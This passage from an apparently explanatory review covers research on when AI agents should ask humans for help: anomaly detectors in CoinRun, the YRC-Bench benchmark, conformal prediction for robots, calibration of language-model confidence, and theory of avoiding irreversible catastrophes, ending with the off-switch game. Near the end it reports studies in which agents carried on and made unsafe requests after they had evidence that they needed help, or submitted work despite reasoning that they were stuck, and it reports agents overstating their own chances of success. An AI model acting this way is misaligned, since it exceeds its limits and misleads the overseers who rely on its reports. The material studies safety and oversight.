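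The frequency of the queries also suggests that the signals did not detect the change. With the threshold set at a given percentile of the training values, the agent asked for help almost exactly that percentage of the time in the new levels. Its overall confidence was about the same after the coin was moved.

The researchers then applied Deep SVDD, hoping it would immediately flag a misplaced coin. It did barely better than the action-based signals on raw images, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels, but clearly better on the agent's internal representation. Its queries came throughout the level instead of mainly at the end, but they had no apparent connection to the coin.

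Finally, Trinh and colleagues had the agent ask at random, with a fixed probability at every step. This did significantly better than all five action-based signals and about as well as Deep SVDD on the internal representation. Many of the random queries come early in the level, when the expert can still steer the agent towards the coin. Every detector did better than no help, but the comparison with random asking shows that this benefit came from the expert's actions, and that the detectors added little or nothing by choosing when to ask.

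### What the agent's internal state lacked

To estimate how much better timing could help, Trinh and colleagues trained two askers as upper bounds, using reinforcement learning on the changed levels themselves with the expert present. At every step, each asker decided whether the weak agent or the expert should act. Both did far better than every other method, and better even than the expert playing alone, so the expert was evidently imperfect. No developer could train an asker this way for a truly unforeseen change, but the results show how much a good asker could gain.

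One of the two askers received the raw image, and the other received the weak agent's internal representation of it.

| Input to the upper-bound asker | Queries when the coin was present | Queries when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Weak agent's internal representation | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

With the raw image, the asker learned to call the expert when the coin appeared. With the internal representation, it asked more than twice as often when there was no coin. It mostly called the expert near ledges, where the coin often was. Someone who could not see coins but knew which places tended to hold a reward might do the same.

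Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal state did not represent the coin. This is plausible, because an agent can earn full reward without recognising the coin if the coin is always at the right-hand wall. The evidence is indirect, since it shows only that one training run found no use for coin information in one late layer. An earlier layer might still have contained some. But the signals based on actions are computed after that late layer, so they have the same limitation. If the agent's representation leaves out the feature that changed, no threshold on its confidence can respond to that feature.

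### When the expert keeps control

In 2026, Czempin and colleagues repeated the experiment but let the expert keep control for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Plaut, who worked on both studies, considers this rule more suitable for high-stakes work, where an expert should take over whenever there is serious doubt.

In this study's baseline, a random choice at the start of each level determines whether the expert or the agent plays the whole level. Two methods did best. In one, the agent asks the expert when its highest action probability is below a threshold, and in the other, called Heuristic, it asks with a fixed probability at every step. Neither an ensemble of networks nor Deep SVDD beat the baseline.

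Heuristic is essentially the random asking that did well in 2024. It works because a long time spent in a level is a sign of trouble. With a 0.5% chance of asking at each step, an agent that gets the coin in 50 steps has a 22% chance of asking first, while one still in the level after 500 steps has a 92% chance of having asked. The highest action probability, which lost to random asking in 2024, probably benefited from the new rule, because an expert who stays in control can go back for the coin, while a single expert action at the wall achieves little.

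Both methods therefore depend on running to the wall being harmless. Plaut acknowledges this for Heuristic and proposes a version of the game in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. Asking only after reaching the wall would not help in that version. The gains were also modest. Average returns ranged from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so even the unaided agent usually got the coin, presumably because the coin was often in its path.

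### A test across 19 environments

Moving the coin in CoinRun is an unusually subtle change, and a detector that misses it might do well elsewhere. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test this more widely. YRC stands for "yield and request control", the choice that duo-ai's coordinator makes at every step. In the benchmark's hardest setting, YRC-0, developers must build the coordinator without access to the expert or to the tasks it will face.

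*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, defines the base penalty as the expert's own average reward per step. As in duo-ai's formula, this is multiplied by α to get the penalty for each step the expert takes. If an expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, the base penalty is 0.1, and at α = 0.5 a coordinator that uses the expert for 20 steps loses 1 point. At α = 1, leaving everything to the expert earns about zero. The benchmark plots a method's average score for values of α up to 1 and takes the area under the curve, so a good method has to work whether the penalty is small or large.

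The 19 environments come from three families:

- Three are grid puzzles, such as finding a key and opening a door. The grid is larger in the test.
- Eleven are video games, including CoinRun. The test levels are harder, but the goal stays the same.
- Five are tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as packing boxes. The test uses new shapes and colours.

Choosing a threshold is difficult under these rules. A developer can't try out several thresholds with an expert who isn't there, on tasks nobody has seen. Danesh and colleagues stage a rehearsal instead, in which each participant plays a stronger role than its own:

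| Role | In the test | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The trained agent | A weaker agent with less training |
| Expert | An expert new to the agent | The trained agent |
| Tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | The training tasks |

The weaker robot-arm agents, for example, learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. The developer picks the threshold that works best in the rehearsal and uses it in the test. The weaker agent should struggle about as much as the trained agent will on the new tasks, so the developer needs a rough idea of how badly the trained agent will do. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not get this match. The rehearsal had worked poorly in many of those, so their results probably overstate how well it works.

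The researchers compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 coordinators. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with the probability chosen in the rehearsal, was again among the strongest methods and beat more sophisticated ones in several environments. Signals based on logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, although they used Deep SVDD with its default settings and tuning might have improved it.

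The upper bound is again a coordinator trained on the test tasks with the expert present. A human judge would be a poor substitute, as duo-ai's *Skyline* explains, because people and AI systems find different situations difficult. Signals came close to the upper bound in three environments, including a grid puzzle with lava, where the dangerous moves are easy to tell from the safe ones. They fell well short in all five robot-arm tasks. In the box-packing task, the best signal scored 0.73 and the weakest version of the upper bound scored 0.83. In the other four tasks, the upper bound was 21% to 40% higher.

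To find the weakness, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of each method at a time with an ideal version. Choosing the threshold with perfect knowledge of the test hardly helped, except in CoinRun and one other environment. Replacing the single threshold with a trained network improved results greatly in 10 of the 19 environments. The rehearsal therefore usually found a good threshold, but one threshold on one number was too simple a rule.

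The trained coordinators also did better in 15 environments when they received the raw observations as well as the agent's internal state. Danesh and colleagues infer that agents trained to work alone learn little usable information about their own uncertainty. This fits the CoinRun result and is a problem for any developer who hopes to add the ability to ask for help to a finished agent.

### A threshold with a stated success rate

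Even a good signal leaves the question of how often an agent with a given threshold will fail. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps failures below a stated rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

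1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, for an option not on the list.
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is at or above the threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of N situations in which a person has already marked the correct option. For each situation, the system computes the score κ = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct option). It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the permitted failure rate. The threshold is 1 − q̂, where q̂ is that score.

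Take nine calibration situations and a permitted failure rate of 20%. Suppose the model gave the correct options these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the probability threshold is 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options meet the threshold and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.75 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl meets the threshold, and the robot uses it without asking.

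The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new situation is of the same kind as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. The system discards the correct option only if the new score is one of the two highest, which has a probability of 2/10. In the other 80% of cases, the correct option remains, and the robot either carries it out or offers it to a person, who is assumed to choose correctly.

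This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If the model often gives the correct option a low probability, the threshold will be low, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, so a particular set can give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 situations and, to be 99% confident of at least 85% success, calibrate for a failure rate of about 11% instead of 15%. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. For the longer tasks, the score uses the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

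In simulated tests with blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closer to the target of 85% than any alternative. The instructions were ambiguous on purpose, with phrases such as "a few blocks". The researchers then had a real robot arm sort toy food according to a person's preferences, which it knew only in part:

| Method | Task success | Steps with a query | Trials with a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, target 75% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
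| Uncalibrated threshold | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never ask | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target almost exactly and asked for help less often than the uncalibrated method. It still needed a person in nearly every trial, because the robot could not have known the missing preferences.

In a test in an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the robot could still fail a task by dropping an object. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards options D and E, the robot still chose a correct plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

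### When the new cases are different

The argument about ranks assumes that the new situation and the calibration situations are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A kitchen with unfamiliar appliances breaks this assumption. If the new situations are harder, their scores will tend to rank highest, and the robot will discard the correct option more than 20% of the time with no indication that this is happening. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes such violations as "all too common".

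A small shift can do only limited damage. The chance of keeping the correct option can fall by at most the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any one event. With a target of 85% and d = 0.1, the chance is still at least 75%. With d = 0.85, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

A change in the agent's surroundings matters only if it changes the agent's errors. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a robot that starts farther from obstacles than it did during calibration. Its pattern of errors may hardly have changed. Errors can also change while the surroundings stay the same. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that changing a system's own control policy can invalidate the guarantee. By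 the same reasoning, a developer who updates the robot's language model would need to recalibrate the robot.

Coverage may fall less in practice than in the worst case. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics problems with a target of covering 88% of cases, then tested it on increasingly different subjects. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum, even on very hard science questions. But the minimum is low when the shift is severe, so a model can stay above it and still miss its target.

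Some methods try to repair the guarantee. If developers can bound the size of the shift, they can allow for it by keeping more options, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes. A robot like KnowNo's would then ask more questions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) considers vehicles or robots that can measure what has changed, such as traffic density. It trains a model to generate artificial data for the observed density and calibrates on that data. Both approaches require developers to know something about the shift beforehand.

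CoinRun illustrates the problem of calibrating an agent on levels that differ from those it meets at deployment. In the original levels, running right is nearly always correct, and the agent does it confidently. A threshold calibrated on those levels would seldom make the agent ask for help. If the coin were then moved, the agent would run right with the same confidence, and the calibration guarantee would no longer apply.

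### Whether a language model's confidence predicts its errors

A confidence signal can be badly *calibrated*, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right less than 90% of the time, or it can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut illustrates the difference with a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. These numbers are inaccurate as probabilities, but an agent that asked for help whenever its confidence fell below 0.85 would ask in exactly the right cases. It is therefore fairly easy to compensate for poor calibration with a well-chosen threshold, but not for poor separation.

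In 2025, Plaut and colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the model's chosen letter as its confidence. Earlier work had found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated, and that models trained further as chat assistants are not. Plaut and colleagues found that more capable chat models were no better calibrated than less capable ones. But further training had only distorted the information about uncertainty, not erased it, since confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones in both kinds of model, and did so better in more capable models.

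A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and developers who use a model through a paid API often can't see its probabilities. Matsnev (2026) reviews the alternatives in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. Running the model many times at each step is slow and expensive, and training a separate error predictor requires labelled examples. The remaining option is to ask the model to state its confidence in words.

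Matsnev has the model output two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in the action and one for its doubt that the request is complete. The agent asks the user only when the second number is high. It should therefore ask when a request for a shirt omits the size, but not when the only difficulty is searching among many similar shirts. Matsnev tested this on simulated, text-based household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. The score combined the share of necessary questions that the agent asked with the share of its questions that were necessary. Averaged over five models, the score was 73% higher than with a single confidence number, and 36% higher than with a single number that the agent could look back on at later steps.

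Stated confidence is much worse at predicting whether a long task will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult programming tasks to three leading models of the time. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success before the work began, at three points along the way, and after reading the finished code.

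| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Success ranked above failure, estimate before | Success ranked above failure, estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

The last two columns give the chance that a random success received a higher estimate than a random failure. Random guessing would give 50%. All three models did slightly worse after reading the code, perhaps because plausible code raised their estimates even when it was wrong. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but the overconfidence is too large to be. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so an agent that asked for help only when its estimate was below 70% would have missed most of its failures.

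Doubts that arose during the work were no better as a guide. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its true success rate. The estimate fell slightly more on successful tasks than on failed ones, so an agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted people about as often when the work was going well as when it was going badly.

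Kaddour and colleagues got more cautious estimates by telling the second agent to look for bugs before it gave a number. In one case where the code failed, the standard reviewer had put the chance of success at 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would drop the new data, and put it at 25%. The share of failed tasks given estimates of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

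For GPT, however, the estimates fell by about the same amount whether or not the code worked. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave much better calibration without the extra computation, but it does not help the agent choose which cases to ask about. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. A larger drop on failed tasks would help the agent choose, but neither difference was statistically significant.

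Disagreement between the models was also a weak warning sign. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the reviewers looked for bugs in the finished code, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right about 38% of those.

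## How many questions it takes to avoid irreparable mistakes

Theorists can work out how many questions an agent needs to ask when a single mistake can be fatal, provided the agent can measure exactly how much each new situation differs from those an expert has already handled. The number depends heavily on how many features are needed to describe a situation.

### Why trial and error fails

Reinforcement learning finds good actions partly by trying bad ones. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where this can't work. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it chooses action a. If it ever chooses b, it enters a state where it earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second environment, a and b swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by choosing an action, and whichever action it chooses leads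 to the trap in one of the two environments.

Most reinforcement learning theory sets aside the problem of irreparable mistakes. Some results assume that the environment contains no traps. Others let the agent restart after each attempt, or compare it only with the best it could still do from its current position. By that last standard, an agent in a trap performs perfectly, because no other action would earn it more reward. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for these settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, since they keep trying actions at random. This behavior is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery or on a spaceship.

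In Kosoy's example, an expert who knows which action leads to the trap can solve the problem with one answer. The problem is harder when the agent faces a new situation at every step.

### A model in which the chances multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that works for T steps. At each step it sees an input, which is a list of n numbers, and either chooses an action or queries the expert, who shows what to do. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe if none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs:

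μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

Regret is the expert's product minus the agent's, and the aim is for it to approach zero as T grows. In ordinary learning theory, it is enough for the average loss per step to approach zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is right 99.9% of the time, which would usually count as success. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent's chance of avoiding a fatal mistake is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%.

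The agent never sees the payoffs. In practice, people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was, so the agent learns only from the expert's answers. It can reuse an answer because of an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If x and x′ are two inputs, then

|payoff at x of the expert's action for x − payoff at x of the expert's action for x′| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

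where L is a constant. Say a doctor has decided what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, doing the same about a 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

### Too many sections to ask about

Plaut and colleagues prove that these assumptions are not enough. If an algorithm's query rate goes to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret goes to 1. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the expert never would.

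The proof constructs a problem that defeats any such agent. The inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The interval is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is right there. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls linearly to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, the steepest drop that local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next, so it can only guess in a section where it has never asked.

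The proof uses more sections than queries but fewer sections than steps, which is always possible for large T if the query rate goes to zero. If there were too few sections, the agent could ask once in each. If there were as many sections as steps, each would be so narrow that the wrong action would be nearly harmless. With L = 1, even an agent that was wrong every time would then avoid an irreparable mistake with a probability of at least about e^(−1/2), or 61%.

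With L = 1, a million steps, 1,000 queries and 10,000 sections, at least 9,000 sections never get a query. In those sections, the agent chooses the wrong action about half the time, and each wrong action carries an average risk of 1/40,000. The average risk per step is therefore about 0.9/80,000. Over a million steps this adds up to 11.25, so the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

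The agent fails even if it knows L and every input in advance. But the proof uses an expert whose policy is a list of coin tosses, with no pattern to learn. A real expert's answers usually have some regularity, and the positive result relies on that.

### An algorithm that can stop asking about most things

Plaut and colleagues now assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One version of the theorem requires the class to have a finite VC dimension d, the measure of flexibility that Charusaie and colleagues used for learning to defer. It also requires inputs random enough that no small region of possible inputs comes up too often. In the other version, an opponent may choose every input, but the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes the opponent can force. This requirement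 is stricter, since the class of rules "act if the number is above some cutoff" has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. The opponent can keep choosing inputs between the closest known cases.

For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw up a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and give each candidate the same weight.
2. At each step, query the expert with a fixed probability p, whatever the input. After each of these answers, reduce the weight of the candidates that disagreed with it.
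3. If there was no random query, pick a candidate at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Among the stored inputs for which the expert chose that same action, find the nearest. If it is farther away than a distance r, query the expert, follow the answer and store the new case.
5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of Hedge, a standard learning method, and limit how often the agent chooses the wrong action. Step 4 limits how dangerous a wrong action can be. If the expert chose the same action for an input within distance r, local generalization implies that the action adds at most L × r to the risk.

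The agent can rely on a nearby case only if the expert took the same action there that the agent is about to take. Suppose a candidate proposes treating a 3.1 mm spot as harmless. If the expert has called a 3 mm spot harmless, the agent goes ahead. If the expert called the 3 mm spot dangerous, and the largest spot recorded as harmless is 1 mm, the agent asks.

The agent needs both the weighted vote and the distance test. With the vote alone, it would make few mistakes, but any of them could be fatal. With the distance test alone, it might choose the wrong action at nearly every step, so r would have to be tiny and the agent would ask almost constantly.

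### What the bounds amount to

With the best settings, Plaut and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, the expected number of queries grows no faster than

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

and that the expected regret shrinks at least as fast as

T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

For one input dimension and a million steps, the distance r is 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the regret is about 0.01. The distance test needs about 10,000 queries to cover a line of length 1 at that spacing. Most of the queries are the random ones, which number about 100,000.

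| Input dimensions (n) | Queries in 1,000,000 steps | Regret | Steps before the query rate falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10^6 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 10^10 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 10^42 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 0.93 | 10^402 |

At this scale, the theorem is already not useful in ten dimensions. The agent may ask at 72% of the steps, and the regret bound exceeds 1 once the logarithm is included, so the bound guarantees nothing. This happens because the number of cases needed to cover the space grows quickly with its dimension. Covering a line at a spacing of one tenth takes ten cases, but covering a ten-dimensional space at the same spacing takes ten billion.

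A photograph or a page of text has far more than ten features. For the largest text representation that Réveillard and colleagues tested, which has 4,096 dimensions, the formula allows a query at 99.9% of a million steps, so the theorem guarantees almost no reduction in queries over that many steps.

These are upper limits, so a well-designed agent might need fewer queries. Real inputs may also be represented with far more numbers than are needed to describe how they vary. If the size and density of a spot on an X-ray were enough to judge the danger, an agent that used only those two features would face a problem in two dimensions instead of thousands.

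A developer who plans for a longer run can set the probability p of a random query lower, but p then stays the same throughout the run. To make the query rate fall over time, the developer can restart the algorithm with a longer planned run each time the previous one ends.

### When actions change what happens next

So far the agent's only goal has been to avoid catastrophe. It also needs to get work done, and its actions affect which situations it faces later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this setting, where the number of possible states can be infinite, some actions are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent.

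Regret now compares the total reward of two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the expert. If the agent falls into a trap at the first step and the expert does not, the agent's regret grows with every later step. The proof splits the regret into two parts:

(expert's reward in the expert's states − expert's reward in the agent's states) + (expert's reward in the agent's states − agent's reward in the agent's states)

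The first bracket is the loss from ending up in worse states than the expert would have reached, and the second is the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. To control the first, the proof applies the catastrophe theorem to the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, with drift from the expert's course as the catastrophe. If the guarantee limits the total risk of drift to δ, the regret is at most (T + 1)δ, since no step is worth more than 1. As T grows, δ goes to zero, and so does the average regret per step. The same algorithm that avoids catastrophe therefore also lets the agent earn nearly as much reward per step as the expert.

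Ignoring constants and logarithms, both the queries and the regret grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, that is about 32,000 queries with one dimension and 534,000 with ten, fewer than in the earlier theorem. The analysis reduces the number of queries by making better use of the fact that one policy in the class always agrees with the expert. If a learner makes M mistakes when it receives every answer, it makes about M/p when it receives each answer with probability p, whereas the earlier analysis gave M/p². In exchange, the risk of catastrophe shrinks slightly more slowly, as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

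Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe these bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. A 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent for agents that can recover from every mistake, so irreversible mistakes don't explain why the bounds are so close to linear. Part of the difficulty is that the agent in the theorem starts with no knowledge. The follow-up suggests giving it a set of earlier examples so that it doesn't have to cover the entire space with queries. Most real agents start with training data, but distribution shift can take them far from any example in it.

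### Agents that consider possible worlds

Another line of work uses probabilities instead of distances. The agent keeps a list of ways the world might be, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it learns. It asks for help when an action would be safe in some of these possible worlds but unsafe in others.

Kosoy's algorithm starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the expert's behaviour. The expert never enters a trap and, in every state, has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the expert might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the expert never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates the step to the expert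 and learns from the result. It removes any hypothesis whose probability falls too low.

If the agent plans about H steps ahead, the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4) and the regret as H^(3/4). From these factors alone, H = 1,000,000 gives 32 delegations and a regret of 32,000 out of a possible million, which looks far better than the results based on distance. But the bound on delegations also grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, the bound rises from 32 to a million, or one delegation per step. A thousand hypotheses is very few for a real environment, and the theorem also requires a finite number of states.

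Kosoy's guarantee is stronger in one respect. It compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the agent can learn to outperform an expert who is safe but seldom makes the best choice. The theorems by Plaut and his co-authors guarantee only that the agent will match the expert.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds, which can include every world a computer program could simulate. Their agent takes the most probable worlds until they account for a share β of its total belief, where β is its degree of pessimism, and picks the policy with the best worst case among those worlds. To decide whether to ask, it draws one possible world and one model of the expert at random from its beliefs. The expert acts instead if it would do better in that world than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin.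 The expert also acts if every policy has a worst case of zero.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose the agent has never deleted a live database. Among its possible worlds is one that behaves exactly like the real world until someone deletes the database, after which all rewards are zero forever. No evidence gathered before a deletion can count against this world, because until then it makes the same predictions as the true one. If β is high enough, the agent takes this world into account and gives deletion a worst-case value of zero. It then does something else or leaves the decision to the expert. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

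(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true world, and c is the initial probability of the doomed version divided by w. With w = 1% and c = 0.1%, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 99.99999%.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to list the forbidden events in advance. The agent also eventually performs at least as well as the expert, and the probability of a query goes to zero. But the agent avoids new events even when they are harmless, so it largely relies on the expert to do anything for the first time. The protection against an event also ends once that event has happened. If the expert deletes one obsolete database, the theorem no longer protects against the agent deleting others, unless those deletions count as a different kind of event.

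Cohen and Hutter give no limit on the number of queries in a run of a given length, and nobody can compute the agent's decisions except in very simple cases. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a later agent that imitates its expert in equally general environments, and its query probability also goes to zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) still calls a practical approximation of pessimistic imitation an open question.

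### How safe, how simple and how similar

All of these results depend on the expert, because an agent with no regret is as dangerous as the person it asks. If the expert has a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the expert and the agent each have about a 0.005% chance of getting through a million steps without one. Plaut and colleagues argue that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no expert is almost always safe at it. They also assume that the expert always answers and follows one fixed policy, unlike the annotators in the study by Mou and colleagues, who tire. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that declines to act instead of asking, and their bound worsens in the same way when there are many dimensions.

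In these models, the expert answers a question by showing the agent what to do. With a permission prompt, a person judges the agent's plan instead. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions when a machine carries it out, even if they would never take those actions by accident themselves. A guarantee that relies on the expert's own choices therefore doesn't apply to permission prompts.

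The requirement of a known policy class is also hard to satisfy. The class has to contain the expert's actual policy, and the agent has to compare a huge number of candidate policies. For a VC dimension of 10, one input dimension and a million steps, the theorem's upper limit on the number of candidates is about 10^56. The algorithm as written could not run with anywhere near that many. Plaut presents the theory as support for a general approach in which an agent mostly follows a standard algorithm and asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar.

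Similarity is the most doubtful assumption. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if every departure from the expert's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee this without constant queries, even for a simple policy class and random inputs. But the distance between two cases has to reflect how much they differ in danger. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, spots of 2.9 and 3.1 mm would be close in size but very different in risk. Likewise, a command that deletes a local branch can look almost the same as one that deletes a colleague's.

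The theorem requires the agent to know the exact distance to the nearest relevant case, but not L or the features that make two situations similar. Pixel distance may be unsuitable, since a CoinRun level with the coin moved is very close to the original in pixels. Plaut considers it an open question whether existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure a suitable distance. He also notes that near misses are hard to fit into such a theory, because a car that stops an inch short of another is in almost the same position as one that hits it, but the outcomes are very different.

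## Whether the agent will ask when it should

The algorithms with guarantees ask because their designers programmed them to call the expert when the nearest known case is too far away. A language-model agent usually has no such rule, so it can carry on without asking even when it has every sign that it needs help.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this gap between evidence and action in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took 102 solvable programming repairs and introduced faults into the working environment. An agent facing any of six of the twelve kinds of fault, such as a source folder it has no permission to change, can continue only with outside help. For each fault, they wrote down in advance what an agent would have to see to know that it needed this help.

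Eight models had up to 80 steps per task. When a task needed outside help, the agents had seen enough evidence to tell that it did in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs ended only when they reached a limit, usually the 80 steps. The agents could have stopped at any point and reported the work as unverified. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after the evidence was complete.

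Evidence in an agent's log does not prove that the model drew the right conclusion from it, but sometimes the model's written reasoning shows that it did. On HiL-Bench, the test with missing details, Trinh and colleagues found that in 45% of the failures they classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 had written in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing a problem to a human, with instructions to use it for faults they could not fix. The agents gathered the same evidence at the same speed, but the share of runs that hit a limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share with an unsafe request after the evidence was complete fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The effect depended heavily on the model. For Kimi K2.5, the share of runs that hit a limit fell by 73 percentage points, while Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only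 19.7% of the runs that needed it. In ten runs, agents unnecessarily handed over a fault that would have cleared after two retries.

### The off-switch game

An instruction can give an agent a reason to ask only if the agent follows it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a reason that would come from the agent's own goal. Their agent's goal is to achieve whatever the human wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

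The agent has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. The human knows U and the agent does not. The agent can do one of three things:

- Act at once, which is worth the average of U over everything the agent considers possible.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human allows it if U is positive and switches the agent off if U is negative.

Let G be the probability that the action is good times the average gain when it is, and let B be the probability that it is bad times the average loss when it is. Acting at once is worth G − B. Waiting is worth G, because the human prevents the losses. The incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

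Δ = G − max(G − B, 0) = min(G, B)

This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

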